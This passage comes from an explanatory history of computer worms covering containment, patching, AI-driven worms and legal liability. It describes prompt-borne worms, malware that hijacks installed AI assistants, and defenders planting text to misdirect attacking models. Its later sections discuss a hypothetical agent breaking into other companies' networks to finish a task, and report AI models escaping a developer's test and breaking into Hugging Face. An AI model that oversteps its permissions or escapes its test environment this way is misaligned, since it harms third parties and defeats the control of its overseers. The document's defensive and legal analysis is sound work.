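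No single update will end an outbreak of an AI-driven worm, as one could with an older worm, but patching is still worth the trouble. An administrator could protect against WannaCry by installing one update everywhere. With an AI-driven worm, it makes more sense to first look for machines whose weaknesses can all be fixed, since fixing two out of three on the same machine may still leave the worm a way in.

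Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to search a network for weaknesses and repair them instead of spreading. A company would have to limit such a tool carefully, because a repair could itself put a machine, such as a hospital scanner, out of service. The tool might be most useful for finding forgotten machines, weak passwords and careless settings, most of which the company can correct the same day without waiting for a vendor.

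## Containment: cutting off, taking over and cleaning infected machines

Patching comes too late for a machine that already carries a worm, but four other responses are possible. Defenders can filter the worm's traffic or isolate the machines that send it. They can exploit a dependency, which is something outside the machine that the worm needs or checks, such as a domain name. If the worm spreads through one company's platform, the company can delete the copies there. Someone can also clean the infected machines remotely, with or without their owners' permission.

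### Blocking Slammer's traffic

Slammer was very easy to filter because all its traffic went to port 1434, which hardly anything important on the Internet used. (A port is a number that identifies which program on a machine should receive a message.) Many sites were blocking the port within an hour, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues in *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003). By then the worm had long since infected almost every vulnerable machine, so the filters relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread. If Slammer had attacked web servers through the standard web port, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm.

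Internet providers were also reluctant to filter. In APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), the network engineer John Kristoff recalls that many of them thought their job was to deliver packets, not to act as a firewall. Most large networks had spare capacity, and they passed the problem on to smaller ones by forwarding the worm's packets. At Kristoff's university, a handful of infected machines filled the entire outside connection. Many big providers eventually added temporary filters. Some of these were still running twenty years later, although Kristoff received no Slammer packets when he listened on about 300 machines for several weeks.

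Kristoff's own remedy was to limit how fast each machine could send data out of the campus using UDP, the simple message format that Slammer used. A machine with a 100-megabit connection could send only 10 megabits per second this way. Ordinary programs never came near that limit, so a machine that reached it was probably infected. A limit like this works against a worm that nobody has seen before.

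In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly filters would have to react to stop a worm like Code Red. They compared blocking the addresses of infected machines with blocking any message that contained the worm's code. A list of addresses must be updated each time the worm infects another machine, while one description of the code matches every copy. They concluded that a successful system would have to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all the paths across the Internet.

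A slower worm gives defenders more time. Code Red doubled every 37 minutes, while the guessed doubling time for an AI-driven worm is two days, roughly 78 times longer. In the growth equation, this stretches the whole curve by the same factor, so a reaction that had to come within ten minutes in 2001 could take thirteen hours, long enough for people to do it by hand. Filtering by content, however, depends on all copies looking alike. Guan and colleagues did not make their worm's code change from copy to copy, but a criminal might. Defenders would then have to rely more on lists of addresses, which someone has to keep updating.

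Speed limits would help much less against an AI-driven worm. It contacts few machines and spends a long time on each, so its traffic might never look excessive.

### Walls inside a network

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts, with firewalls that allow only necessary traffic between them. Guan and colleagues recommend it against worms like theirs and call their own undivided test network a worst case.

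At the invented company from the patching example, the worm can get into 4,000 of 10,000 machines. Suppose the company divides its network into 100 segments of 100 machines, each with 40 that the worm can enter. Inside a segment the worm spreads as fast as before and may take all 40. The outcome depends on how many other segments each infected segment infects. If the average is one half, the expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or two segments, and the worm gets at most 80 machines on average instead of 4,000. If the average is above one, the worm can still reach most of the company. Ordinary conveniences such as an administrator's password that works everywhere or a backup server that connects to everything raise the average.

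Isolating a single machine is the smallest version of the same idea, and it has to be fast. *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026), by Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, cites an industry figure that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to another machine or a more powerful account. Yet companies can take days to act on an alarm, because the team that sees it often has to ask other departments before disconnecting anything. Hutchins argues that some alarms, such as those for reading passwords out of a computer's memory, are so rarely false that software should disconnect the machine and lock the stolen account at once. If the alarm turns out to be false, the company can reconnect the machine, whereas it can't undo an attack that has encrypted the whole network.

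None of this requires AI, which Hutchins thinks is an advantage. But automatic isolation gives attackers something new to exploit. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) examines how they could manipulate automated responses to disrupt a business. A worm could deliberately set off alarms on a hospital's machines so that the hospital's own defences switch those machines off. It seems sensible to let software disconnect an office laptop but require a person's approval to disconnect a ventilator.

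### The domain name that stopped WannaCry

On the afternoon of 12 May 2017, Hutchins ran a copy of WannaCry on a test machine, saw it try to contact an unregistered domain name, and registered the name. This was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand such names in the previous year and pointed each one at a sinkhole to count the infected machines and help warn their owners (MalwareTech, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, 2017).

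WannaCry used the domain name differently, stopping if it got an answer. Hutchins did not know this, and was puzzled when another analyst could not get the same copy to run. A colleague then read the code and mistakenly reported that registering the name had set off the encryption. Hutchins tested this by blocking a test machine's access to the domain. The worm encrypted the machine's files, which meant that the registration had been stopping it everywhere else. Within an hour, the number of machines contacting the sinkhole rose from about 5,000 to 200,000, TechCentral reported.

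Hutchins thinks WannaCry's domain check was more likely a clumsy attempt to avoid study than the deliberate off switch many people assumed it was. Some test environments answer every request for a domain name, including names that don't exist, so a program that gets an answer for a made-up name may be running in one. WannaCry always checked the same name, so once someone had registered it, every copy with Internet access got an answer and stopped.

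Registering the domain was good practice, but its effect on the worm was luck. The protection worked only if infected machines could reach the domain, so an administrator who blocked the name as suspicious would have disabled it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped make sure nobody mistook the sinkhole for a criminal's server. The worm's author could also get around the protection by changing one line. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) described a new version with a different domain, which Check Point had also registered. Sophos, another security company, found in 2019 that nearly all the copies still circulating skipped the check, though in most of them the encryption no longer worked.

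Looking for such dependencies takes little effort, and analysts should do it for any worm. An AI-driven worm may have an unusual one, because its model reads the text it finds on a target. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese proposed in 2024 that defenders plant text there to mislead an attacking model or trap it in pointless work, and reported success in over 95% of their tests. Attackers will presumably train or instruct their models to ignore such text. But as long as models have trouble telling instructions from other text, defenders can exploit the same weakness that prompt-borne worms use to spread.

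### Removing Shai-Hulud from npm

npm is the main library of ready-made code for JavaScript programmers. The code-sharing company GitHub, which Microsoft owns, runs it. When a developer installed a package containing the Shai-Hulud worm, a script searched the developer's machine for passwords and access tokens, which are long codes that let software log in. The worm used any npm token it found to publish infected versions of that developer's own packages. Every new copy therefore had to pass through GitHub's servers.

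GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September 2025. According to its post *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*, GitHub stopped the copying by removing more than 500 packages and blocking uploads that matched known signs of the worm. It could do this without a court order or the cooperation of a hundred registries, which the defenders against Conficker had needed. However, deleting a package does not disable stolen tokens. On 24 November a new version of the worm reached almost 800 packages and posted stolen credentials in more than 25,000 public GitHub repositories. This version tried to delete the victim's files if it could not steal anything or spread.

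GitHub has since changed how publishing works:

| Change | Date | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing tokens expire after 7 days by default and 90 at most | October 2025 | Using a token long after stealing it |
| Maintainers can require a person to approve each release with a two-factor login | May 2026 | Publishing with only a stolen token |
| Important accounts cannot publish for 72 hours after a change of email address or use of a recovery code | June 2026 | Taking over a maintainer's account |
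| The new version of npm does not run installation scripts unless the user approves them | Announced June 2026 | Stealing credentials the moment someone installs a package |
| GitHub's updating tool waits three days before proposing a new release | July 2026 | Reaching other projects before anyone notices |

The token limits are weaker than GitHub's original plan, which set a flat seven-day lifetime. Gooding (2025) reported in *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub’s New npm Security Plan* that maintainers broadly supported the plan but worried about automated publishing and managing the tokens. During an outbreak, the difference between a seven-day limit and a ninety-day one hardly matters. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised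 42 Packages* (2026).

The approval step and the three-day wait are more useful because they slow down a cycle that otherwise takes minutes. But approval is optional, and waiting helps only if somebody finds the bad release in the meantime. GitHub says the wait doesn't delay patching because security fixes skip it.

GitHub also encouraged trusted publishing, in which a project's build system proves its identity to npm and gets short-lived permission to publish, so there is no permanent token to steal. Attackers responded by hijacking the build systems. *The TanStack NPM Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (Security Boulevard, 2026) calls the May worm the first documented one whose packages carried valid certificates of origin. It reached more than 170 packages on npm and its Python counterpart in a day. In August another successor, ChainDrop, also spread through packages with valid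 certificates, after attackers took over one maintainer's GitHub account. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) puts the number of packages at over 430. The two billion installs are the packages' normal traffic, not a count of infections. In both attacks, the certificates correctly showed users where the packages came from.

Removing malicious packages takes longer than it could, partly for good reasons. npm receives more than 30,000 packages every day, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. GitHub scans them all, but a person confirms each detection before anyone acts on it, because a false-alarm rate of even 1% would block about 300 legitimate packages a day. npm also restricts the removal of packages that other packages depend on. That rule kept the malicious TanStack files available for hours, according to devtake's *TanStack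 npm supply chain postmortem*. The scanner also misses some malicious code. In September 2026 the security company Aikido found four new releases containing a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*.

The developers' machines remain infected after GitHub cleans up its registry. According to Walton (2026), in *Mini Shai Hulud*, the May worm attached itself to two programming tools, VS Code and Claude Code, so that it would survive a restart. The security company Wiz advised ChainDrop's victims to rebuild their machines and replace every exposed credential. Replacing credentials needs care, because the May worm "punishes you for revoking your token", according to Security Boulevard's headline. Owners of infected machines therefore have good reason to isolate them and back up their files before revoking anything.

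*Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the same cycle of theft and publication in all the 2026 outbreaks. Removing packages has contained each worm effectively, but GitHub's changes have not yet stopped new worms from reaching hundreds of packages.

### Welchia, the worm that installed patches

On 18 August 2003, a week after Blaster appeared, someone released a worm to remove it. Welchia, also called Nachi, entered Windows machines through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Welchia was programmed to delete itself at the start of 2004.

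Welchia searched for machines by sending floods of short test messages, and on many networks this traffic did more damage than Blaster had. The worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and call centres, clogged the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and infected cash machines at two banks. In September an infection at the US State Department interrupted the system for checking visa applicants against security lists.

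Welchia's author may well have meant to help, but the worm patched and restarted machines without the testing and scheduling that administrators usually do. An administrator whose servers restarted without warning had nobody to call and could not easily tell whether the worm was helpful or hostile. Nobody could correct the worm's behaviour after its release. Cleaning other people's machines requires someone who has permission, can limit the operation and will take responsibility for mistakes.

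### Clean-ups with a court's permission

US authorities have tried to meet those conditions by going to court. Three operations show how their methods developed:

| Operation | What the authorities did | Machines in the US | What they left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Took over the controlling servers and told infected machines to stop running the malware | Hundreds of thousands | The malware itself, which started again whenever the machine did |
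| Exchange web shells, 2021 | Used the attackers' hidden access pages to delete those same pages | Hundreds | The original flaw and any other malware |
| PlugX, announced January 2025 | Sent the malware's own command to delete itself | About 4,258 | Infected USB sticks, which could spread it again |

Coreflood was a botnet that stole banking passwords. The Justice Department seized its servers and domain names, and a non-profit organisation ran replacement servers that kept sending infected machines a command to stop the malware. Within about ten days, requests from infected American machines fell from nearly 800,000 a day to under 100,000. The FBI removed the malware only from machines whose owners had agreed in writing, about 19,000 across two dozen organisations.

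In 2021 the FBI deleted web shells from hacked Microsoft Exchange email servers without first asking the owners. Web shells are hidden pages that accept commands, and attackers had left them on the servers after breaking in. Microsoft had released a patch on 2 March, but installing it did not remove a web shell that was already there. On 9 April a judge in Texas let the FBI copy the remaining shells as evidence and delete them. Owners received notice afterwards.

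PlugX was a spying tool that spread on USB sticks. The French security company Sekoia acquired the address that one version contacted for commands, and French police worked with the FBI to remove PlugX from infected machines. Each country decided whether to clean the machines on its own territory. The FBI tested beforehand that the deletion command would not affect anything else on the machine.

### What US law allows

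US law bans unauthorised access to computers and makes no exception for people trying to help, so a researcher who deletes a worm from a stranger's machine takes a legal risk. The ban exempts lawfully authorised police investigations. For Coreflood, the government used laws that let a civil court order an end to ongoing fraud and illegal interception. The later operations relied on search warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure.

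Before December 2016, a US judge could generally issue a search warrant only for property in the judge's own district, so one warrant could not cover a botnet spread across the country. An amendment now lets one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more districts. The police must still show probable cause, specify what they will search for and seize, and make reasonable efforts to notify owners. The government treats copying and then deleting malware as a form of seizure. Installing a patch is harder to describe as seizure, and the FBI did not patch the Exchange servers. A US warrant also gives no authority over machines in other countries.

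The main objection is that the owners are victims, and the police enter their computers without their permission. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the 2016 amendment partly for this reason. A command that works in the FBI's laboratory might also break an unusual machine, and an owner might have wanted to preserve the evidence. But an infected machine can harm strangers, and its owner may be impossible to reach. The case for the Exchange operation was strong because owners had had over a month of public warnings and the FBI deleted only the attackers' files, but this argument would not justify a general power to repair people's computers.

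Internet providers could cut off infected computers without entering them. In 2010 Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed that providers quarantine these computers, then clean and update them so they could reconnect. Schneier on Security's *Internet Quarantines* points out that some private networks already tested computers before admitting them. An employer can do this fairly easily because it owns the computers. A household that loses its connection may also lose its telephone and burglar alarm, so a provider would need to leave emergency services working and give people a quick way to appeal.

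Remote clean-up would be hard to use against an AI-driven worm. In all three operations, the authorities sent commands through a channel the attackers had left open. A worm that receives no commands has no such channel, so police would have to break into each machine, perhaps through a different weakness every time. Courts can also be slow. The Exchange warrant came 38 days after the patch, which is long enough for a worm that doubles every two days to grow from one infection to more than 500,000. Judges can act faster in an emergency, but they still need someone to show them a command that works and is safe.

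Whoever cleans an infected machine should first copy the worm's instructions and logs, because wiping the machine may destroy the only record of whether someone told the model to spread.

### Where the model runs

An AI-driven worm depends most on its language model. If the worm sends its prompts to a company's service, the company can revoke its access, and every copy that uses the account immediately stops getting responses. This would work much like the domain name that stopped WannaCry by luck, except that the company would be cutting off the worm deliberately.

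An AI company would find it harder to cut off a worm that used its victims' accounts. Shai-Hulud already collects many kinds of credentials, and Guan and colleagues deliberately kept their worm from using any keys to commercial models that it found. Something similar happened outside the laboratory in August 2025, when malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, used AI assistants already installed on developers' machines to search for files worth stealing. To stop a worm that did this, an AI company would have to recognise its requests across thousands of legitimate accounts. Closing each account would also cut off a paying customer, possibly while they were dealing with the outbreak. Blocking only the worm's requests would be better, if the company can tell them apart from the customer's.

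Revocation also leaves the attacker's software, and possibly stolen passwords, on the infected machines, and the worm could switch to another company's model. AI companies would therefore need to warn one another as well as the machines' owners.

A worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines can't be stopped by closing an account. Guan and colleagues stress that their worm has no single point whose removal would stop it. Within one network, however, most copies depended on a few machines with powerful chips. A company can set its firewalls so that those machines accept requests only from the computers that need them. Copies elsewhere would then have no model to use until the worm captured another machine with a suitable chip or took over one of the approved computers.

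Ordinary methods of isolating infected machines work whatever model the worm uses. Guan and colleagues' prototype also left recognisable traces, such as login keys it had added to machines and repeated attempts to use the same stolen passwords across the network. They warn that it left these traces because they chose not to hide the worm, and that a criminal could tell the model to hide them.

A worm that spread as slowly as the one in Toronto would give defenders time to respond. That worm took about five days to reach half of 33 machines, or a little over three machines a day. If someone had noticed it on the first day and the company had isolated the infected machines by the end of the second, it would have infected only about seven. Nobody could have done that with Slammer. But a company that spends a week deciding who may disconnect a server would lose that time. An attacker could also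 have the worm spread quietly and do all its damage on one day, so a slow start would not mean that the damage will be limited.

The closest precedent for a prompt-borne worm is npm. The company that runs an email assistant can search its stored messages for the infectious text, delete it and block new copies without accessing customers' computers. It would also need to search the assistants' saved memories, since one surviving copy could restart the spread. The text may vary between copies, and an overly broad filter would delete legitimate mail.

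### White blood cells

Clark suggests that people may need to release AI agents onto the Internet to act as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. A capable agent could avoid some of the problems Welchia caused by recognising a cash machine and leaving it alone, limiting its own traffic, or writing to the owner before restarting anything.

It would still be entering machines without permission. To reach the ones most in need of help, it would have to break into them, and an emergency team that saw it arrive could not easily tell it from the worm. Attackers could disguise their own agents as defenders or try to take over the real ones. The biological comparison is also imperfect, since white blood cells work inside one body, while the Internet's machines belong to millions of owners with different wishes. (White blood cells also sometimes attack healthy tissue.)

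Hutchins also argues on MalwareTech that a defending agent has the harder job. An attacking agent needs to reach its goal and usually gets a clear signal when a step has worked. A defending agent has to sort through far more information, work out where the intruder has been and what it took, and avoid false alarms, legal trouble and interruptions to the business. Hutchins expects the best attacking agents to beat defensive ones that only react. This forecast rests partly on his impression that AI companies have put more effort into finding flaws than into defence, which could change.

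The better version of Clark's idea is an agent that stays on machines whose owners have agreed to it, with limits on what it may change and a person who can stop it. Such programs are older than hostile worms. Moore and colleagues trace the term "worm" to John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox PARC, who used it in 1982 for harmless programs that moved around the laboratory's network doing maintenance. Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and in the morning found dozens of crashed machines and the worm still trying to start itself on others. They stopped it by broadcasting a message that every copy was programmed to obey, on a network where the laboratory owned all the machines.

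## Criminal law and liability: whose intent counts

Shoch and Hupp's runaway worm was embarrassing but not criminal. Six years after they described it, Robert Morris's worm crashed strangers' machines. A federal jury convicted him, though he apparently had not meant to crash anything. AI-driven worms could make such cases more common, because a program that chooses its own attacks will often do things its owner did not plan.

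### United States v. Morris

Prosecutors charged Morris under a 1986 provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), still the main American hacking law. The provision punished anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or keeps legitimate users off the machine, if this costs others at least $1,000 in a year. Federal interest computers were roughly those of the government and banks, plus any others involved in a crime that crossed state lines.

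Morris appealed, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled on his case in *United States v. Morris* (1991). His main argument was that the word "intentionally" in the statute required the government to prove he meant both to get into the computers and to stop people from using them.

The worm's design suggests that Morris meant no such thing. He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether a machine already had a copy before adding another. He feared that administrators would program their machines to report a copy falsely, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often these checks would happen. If copies elsewhere tried an infected machine 70 times in a day, it would gain about ten extra copies. He also expected copies to be erased whenever owners shut their machines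 down, but owners did so only every week or two.

The judges upheld the conviction, concluding that the government had to prove intent only for the access. They found the provision's punctuation inconclusive, so they looked at its history. Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage in the 1984 version, but in 1986 it put "intentionally" only before the access. It had wanted to protect people who accidentally open someone else's files, which is a concern about access. The judges acknowledged that some passages in the committee reports supported the opposite reading.

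Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorisation, because he was allowed to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and to send mail from them to other machines. The judges replied that he had used a hole in the mail program to get into other machines, rather than using the program to send mail, and that his worm had also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

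The trial judge sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the cost of his supervision. He could have gone to prison for up to five years. His lack of malice probably led to a lighter sentence, but it did not prevent his conviction.

Under the ruling, someone who deliberately sends a program into strangers' computers is responsible for the damage even if a miscalculation makes the program do more harm than they planned. But the rule depends on a deliberate break-in. Congress has since split the offence into three versions. The most serious covers people who send harmful code and mean to cause damage, and carries up to ten years in prison for a typical first offence. The other two still require intentional access, and cover people who cause damage recklessly (up to five years) or without recklessness (up to one).

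### ILOVEYOU, a suspect without a crime

In May 2000 investigators took days to trace the ILOVEYOU worm to Manila and to Onel de Guzman, a computing student whose college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program that stole Internet passwords. But the Philippines had no law against releasing a worm. Prosecutors tried a 1998 law about credit cards and similar "access devices", along with ordinary property offences. The Department of Justice dropped the charges in August because those laws did not apply. The United States could not extradite de Guzman either, since its treaty with the Philippines required the act to be a crime in both countries.

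Twenty years later de Guzman told the journalist Geoff White that he had written the worm to get online for free with other people's passwords and had not foreseen how far it would go. Under the Morris ruling, his failure to foresee the spread would not have been a defence to a charge of unauthorised access.

The Philippine Congress was already working on an electronic commerce bill. The president signed it on 14 June 2000, six weeks after the outbreak. It included a section against hacking and viruses, with a penalty of six months to three years in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 pesos, then about $2,300. The law could not apply to de Guzman, because the constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them.

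The Philippine authorities had a suspect who had acted on purpose, but they could not charge him because no law made the act a crime. Most countries now have a suitable law, but if an AI agent spread without instructions, there might be no person to charge.

### Crimes that cross borders

The Budapest Convention, formally the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, is a treaty meant to prevent gaps like the Philippine one. The Council set up the drafting committee in 1997, before ILOVEYOU, and the treaty opened for signature in November 2001, eighteen months after the worm. Because of that timing, people sometimes credit ILOVEYOU for the treaty, but the worm at most strengthened the case for finishing it.

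Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must outlaw acts such as accessing a computer without permission and seriously hindering its operation. Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, so these shared offences make requests less likely to fail. Members must also be able to order companies to preserve data at short notice, and must keep a contact point that foreign police can reach at any hour. Around eighty countries have joined, including the United States and, since 2018, the Philippines. Russia and China have not, so some worm authors could find refuge there.

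The power to preserve data may be the most useful part of the treaty against an AI-driven worm. If the worm used a commercial model, the AI company's logs might be the only record of who told it to do what, and companies routinely delete old logs.

The treaty is less useful when no person committed a crime. Its main offences all require intent. Members must also make companies liable when poor supervision lets "a natural person" commit one of these crimes for the company's benefit, but an AI agent is not a natural person.

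### Did punishment deter worm writers?

The people whom police did catch were mostly young, and mostly got off lightly:

| Worm | Author | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | Robert Morris | Probation, community service and a fine |
| Melissa, 1999 | David Smith | 20 months in prison |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Onel de Guzman | Charges dropped |
| Anna Kournikova, 2001 | Jan de Wit | 150 hours of community service |
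| A variant of Blaster, 2003 | Jeffrey Parson | 18 months in prison |
| Sasser, 2004 | Sven Jaschan | 21 months, suspended, and 30 hours of community service |

Like Blaster, Sasser infected Windows machines without any action by the user, and it disrupted airlines, banks and the British coastguard. Jaschan, a German student, wrote it at 17, so a juvenile court tried him. By then a security company had already hired him.

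Police found Jaschan because acquaintances informed on him in the hope of a reward. Microsoft had set up a $5 million fund in November 2003 and offered $250,000 per worm for information leading to the conviction of whoever wrote Blaster and another worm, Sobig. It later made the same offer for MyDoom and Conficker. None of the four offers led to the conviction of a worm's original author. Microsoft had offered no reward for Sasser when Jaschan's acquaintances approached the company, but two of them shared $250,000 after his conviction.

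The rewards are decent evidence that money persuades people to inform on worm writers, but poor evidence that fear of being caught deters them. Jaschan released Sasser about six months after Microsoft announced the fund and eight months after Parson's arrest, so neither stopped him. But nobody can count the students who thought about writing a worm and decided against it. Large worms became rarer after 2004, but the Windows firewall probably explains much of that, so the decline is weak evidence that punishment works as a deterrent.

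Conviction was also unlikely. Of the nine major outbreaks from Morris to NotPetya, only the first led to the original author's conviction. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. If so, giving Jaschan five years in prison would probably have done little to deter the next worm writer.

The evidence is somewhat better for a related crime, attacks that knock computers offline by flooding them with traffic. Using data from 106 countries between 2004 and 2008, *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) estimated that enforcing the Budapest Convention reduced such attacks by at least 11.8%, though some shifted to other countries. The effect is modest. Many of those attackers wanted money, so it is hard to know whether enforcement would also deter a teenager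 showing off, let alone a government.

### Why software companies rarely paid

A worm author can almost never pay for the damage, while the company whose flawed software let the worm in usually can. Yet software makers have largely escaped liability, for several reasons. Their licences disclaim responsibility for defects and cap any refund. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, which is what most worm victims suffer. A software maker can also blame the criminal who wrote the worm and, in most of the outbreaks in this history, the owner who had not installed an available patch. (Victims who turned to their insurers instead ran into disputes of another kind.)

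Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig proposed in 2005 that courts recognise a new wrong, "negligent enablement of cybercrime", so that victims could sue companies for careless security. Opponents of such liability reply that all large programs have flaws and that lawsuits would hurt small developers the most. The Biden administration asked Congress in 2023 to make software companies liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, but Congress had not passed such a law by the time Biden left office.

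The European Union has gone further, with two laws that take effect in stages. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and manufacturers must generally provide security updates for at least five years. Under these rules, Microsoft could hardly have sold Windows XP with its firewall turned off by default. Fines go up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the act mostly doesn't cover services that run entirely on a company's own servers, as many AI models do.

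The revised Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation for harm caused by defective products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and online services, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The maker cannot avoid liability by blaming a hacker who exploited the defect or by relying on a clause in the licence.

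The directive would still have done little for most victims of past worms. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to their property or loss of their personal data, so a company whose factory stopped for a week would get nothing. A patient injured because a worm shut down a hospital could sue, but the software maker would have a fairly good defence if the hospital had ignored an available update. The directive better fits cases where the maker left a flaw unrepaired for months. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

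### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent breaks in?

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to an AI agent.

Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet web browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and got back instructions for what to click, but only the user's browser contacted Amazon. The judges reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" breaks in, that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant was a tool. They concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, so Perplexity was unlikely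 to be liable.

During the hearing, a judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. The court did not have to answer. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief siding with Perplexity, welcomed the decision partly because it did not decide such questions. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and their reasoning may not apply to an agent that contacts other people's computers directly from its developer's servers.

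Under the ruling, the agent itself cannot be the criminal. Prosecutors have to find a person or a company to charge, and who that might be depends on how the spread began.

### A person launches the worm

Someone who deliberately releases an AI-driven worm is in much the same legal position as Morris. The operator may not know which machines the worm will enter or which weaknesses it will use, but Morris did not know exactly which machines his worm would reach either. Intending the worm to enter machines without permission is enough. If the worm then shuts down a hospital, not having intended that harm is no defense, and a prosecutor who can prove recklessness can ask for a longer sentence.

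A US executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr.

A worm that spreads through prompts would be a little harder to prosecute than Morris's. The Second Circuit relied on Morris not having used the mail program for its intended purpose. Somebody who emails infectious text to an AI assistant could argue that the assistant is meant to read email and did so. A prosecutor would answer that making it hand over private messages is no more an intended use than exploiting the hole in the mail program was. The prosecutor would probably have the better argument, especially if the text also contained instructions to delete things, because the CFAA separately bans deliberately causing damage by sending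 a "command".

Prosecutors would struggle to convict the company that developed the model as an accomplice, because an accomplice has to intend to help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court refused to treat social media companies as accomplices in a terrorist attack merely because terrorists had used services open to everyone. An AI company that kept serving an account after recognising the worm's requests would have a much weaker defence.

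Victims could also sue the developer for negligence, for example if itrele​ased a model that was good at breaking into computers without giving the model strong safeguards. They would have to show that the misuse was foreseeable and that more care would have prevented it. The developer of an open-weight model can argue that anyone could have removed the safeguards or used a rival's model instead. The new EU directive exempts free software that its makers supply outside any business, but a company that publishes a model as part of its business could not count on that exemption.

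### A lawful task goes wrong

In the hard case from the start of this history, a company told an agent to finish a calculation by morning, and the agent spread a program onto the networks of three other companies. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user who gave the order might be the one who "accessed" those networks. But the user did not access them intentionally. In its manual, the Justice Department tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (quoted in Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The user, who had given an ordinary order, knew none of those facts.

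That would change if the user checked at midnight, saw the agent inside another company's network, and let it continue. American courts also treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. So an employer who turned off the agent's activity log to avoid learning of any wrongdoing might face greater legal risk than one who never considered the possibility.

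The developer probably lacks criminal intent too. Lawyers at Alston & Bird (2026) note that a rogue agent may act without malicious intent, simply pursuing its goal by methods that exceed its permission. Morris does not help the prosecution, because neither the user nor the developer meant to enter anyone's machine.

The victims would therefore do better with a civil claim for negligence, which does not require intent. A court would ask what a careful company would have done. It might look at whether the user gave the agent more passwords than it needed and left it unsupervised, or whether the developer had seen similar behaviour in tests and failed to warn customers. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued that because AI systems have no intentions of their own, courts should hold the people who build and use them to objective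 standards such as reasonable care.

The argument is persuasive, but reasonable care is hard to define when experts cannot predict what a model will do, and the user and the developer will each blame the other. The three companies would also have to overcome the rule against claims for purely financial loss. Crashed machines and ruined files may count as property damage, but consultants' fees for a week of investigation may not. They could claim nothing under the EU directive because they are companies. American product liability is less settled, because courts have often treated software as a service. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed.

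In October 2026 US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, also proposed changing the criminal law. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), their AI Agent Accountability Act would punish operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage. It would also punish developers who fail to take reasonable precautions and who know, or should know, that their agent can hack.

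The sleeping user would probably be safe under this bill, but the developer might not be. Every leading developer knows that its models can hack, so a trial would mostly be about whether its precautions were reasonable. That would make a form of negligence a crime, and Murphy wants executives to face prison. Supporters see prison as the only penalty a rich company would fear, but it is a severe punishment for misjudging a technology that its own makers do not fully understand.

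### A developer's test escapes

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed break-ins of their own. Lawyers disagree about these cases more than any others.

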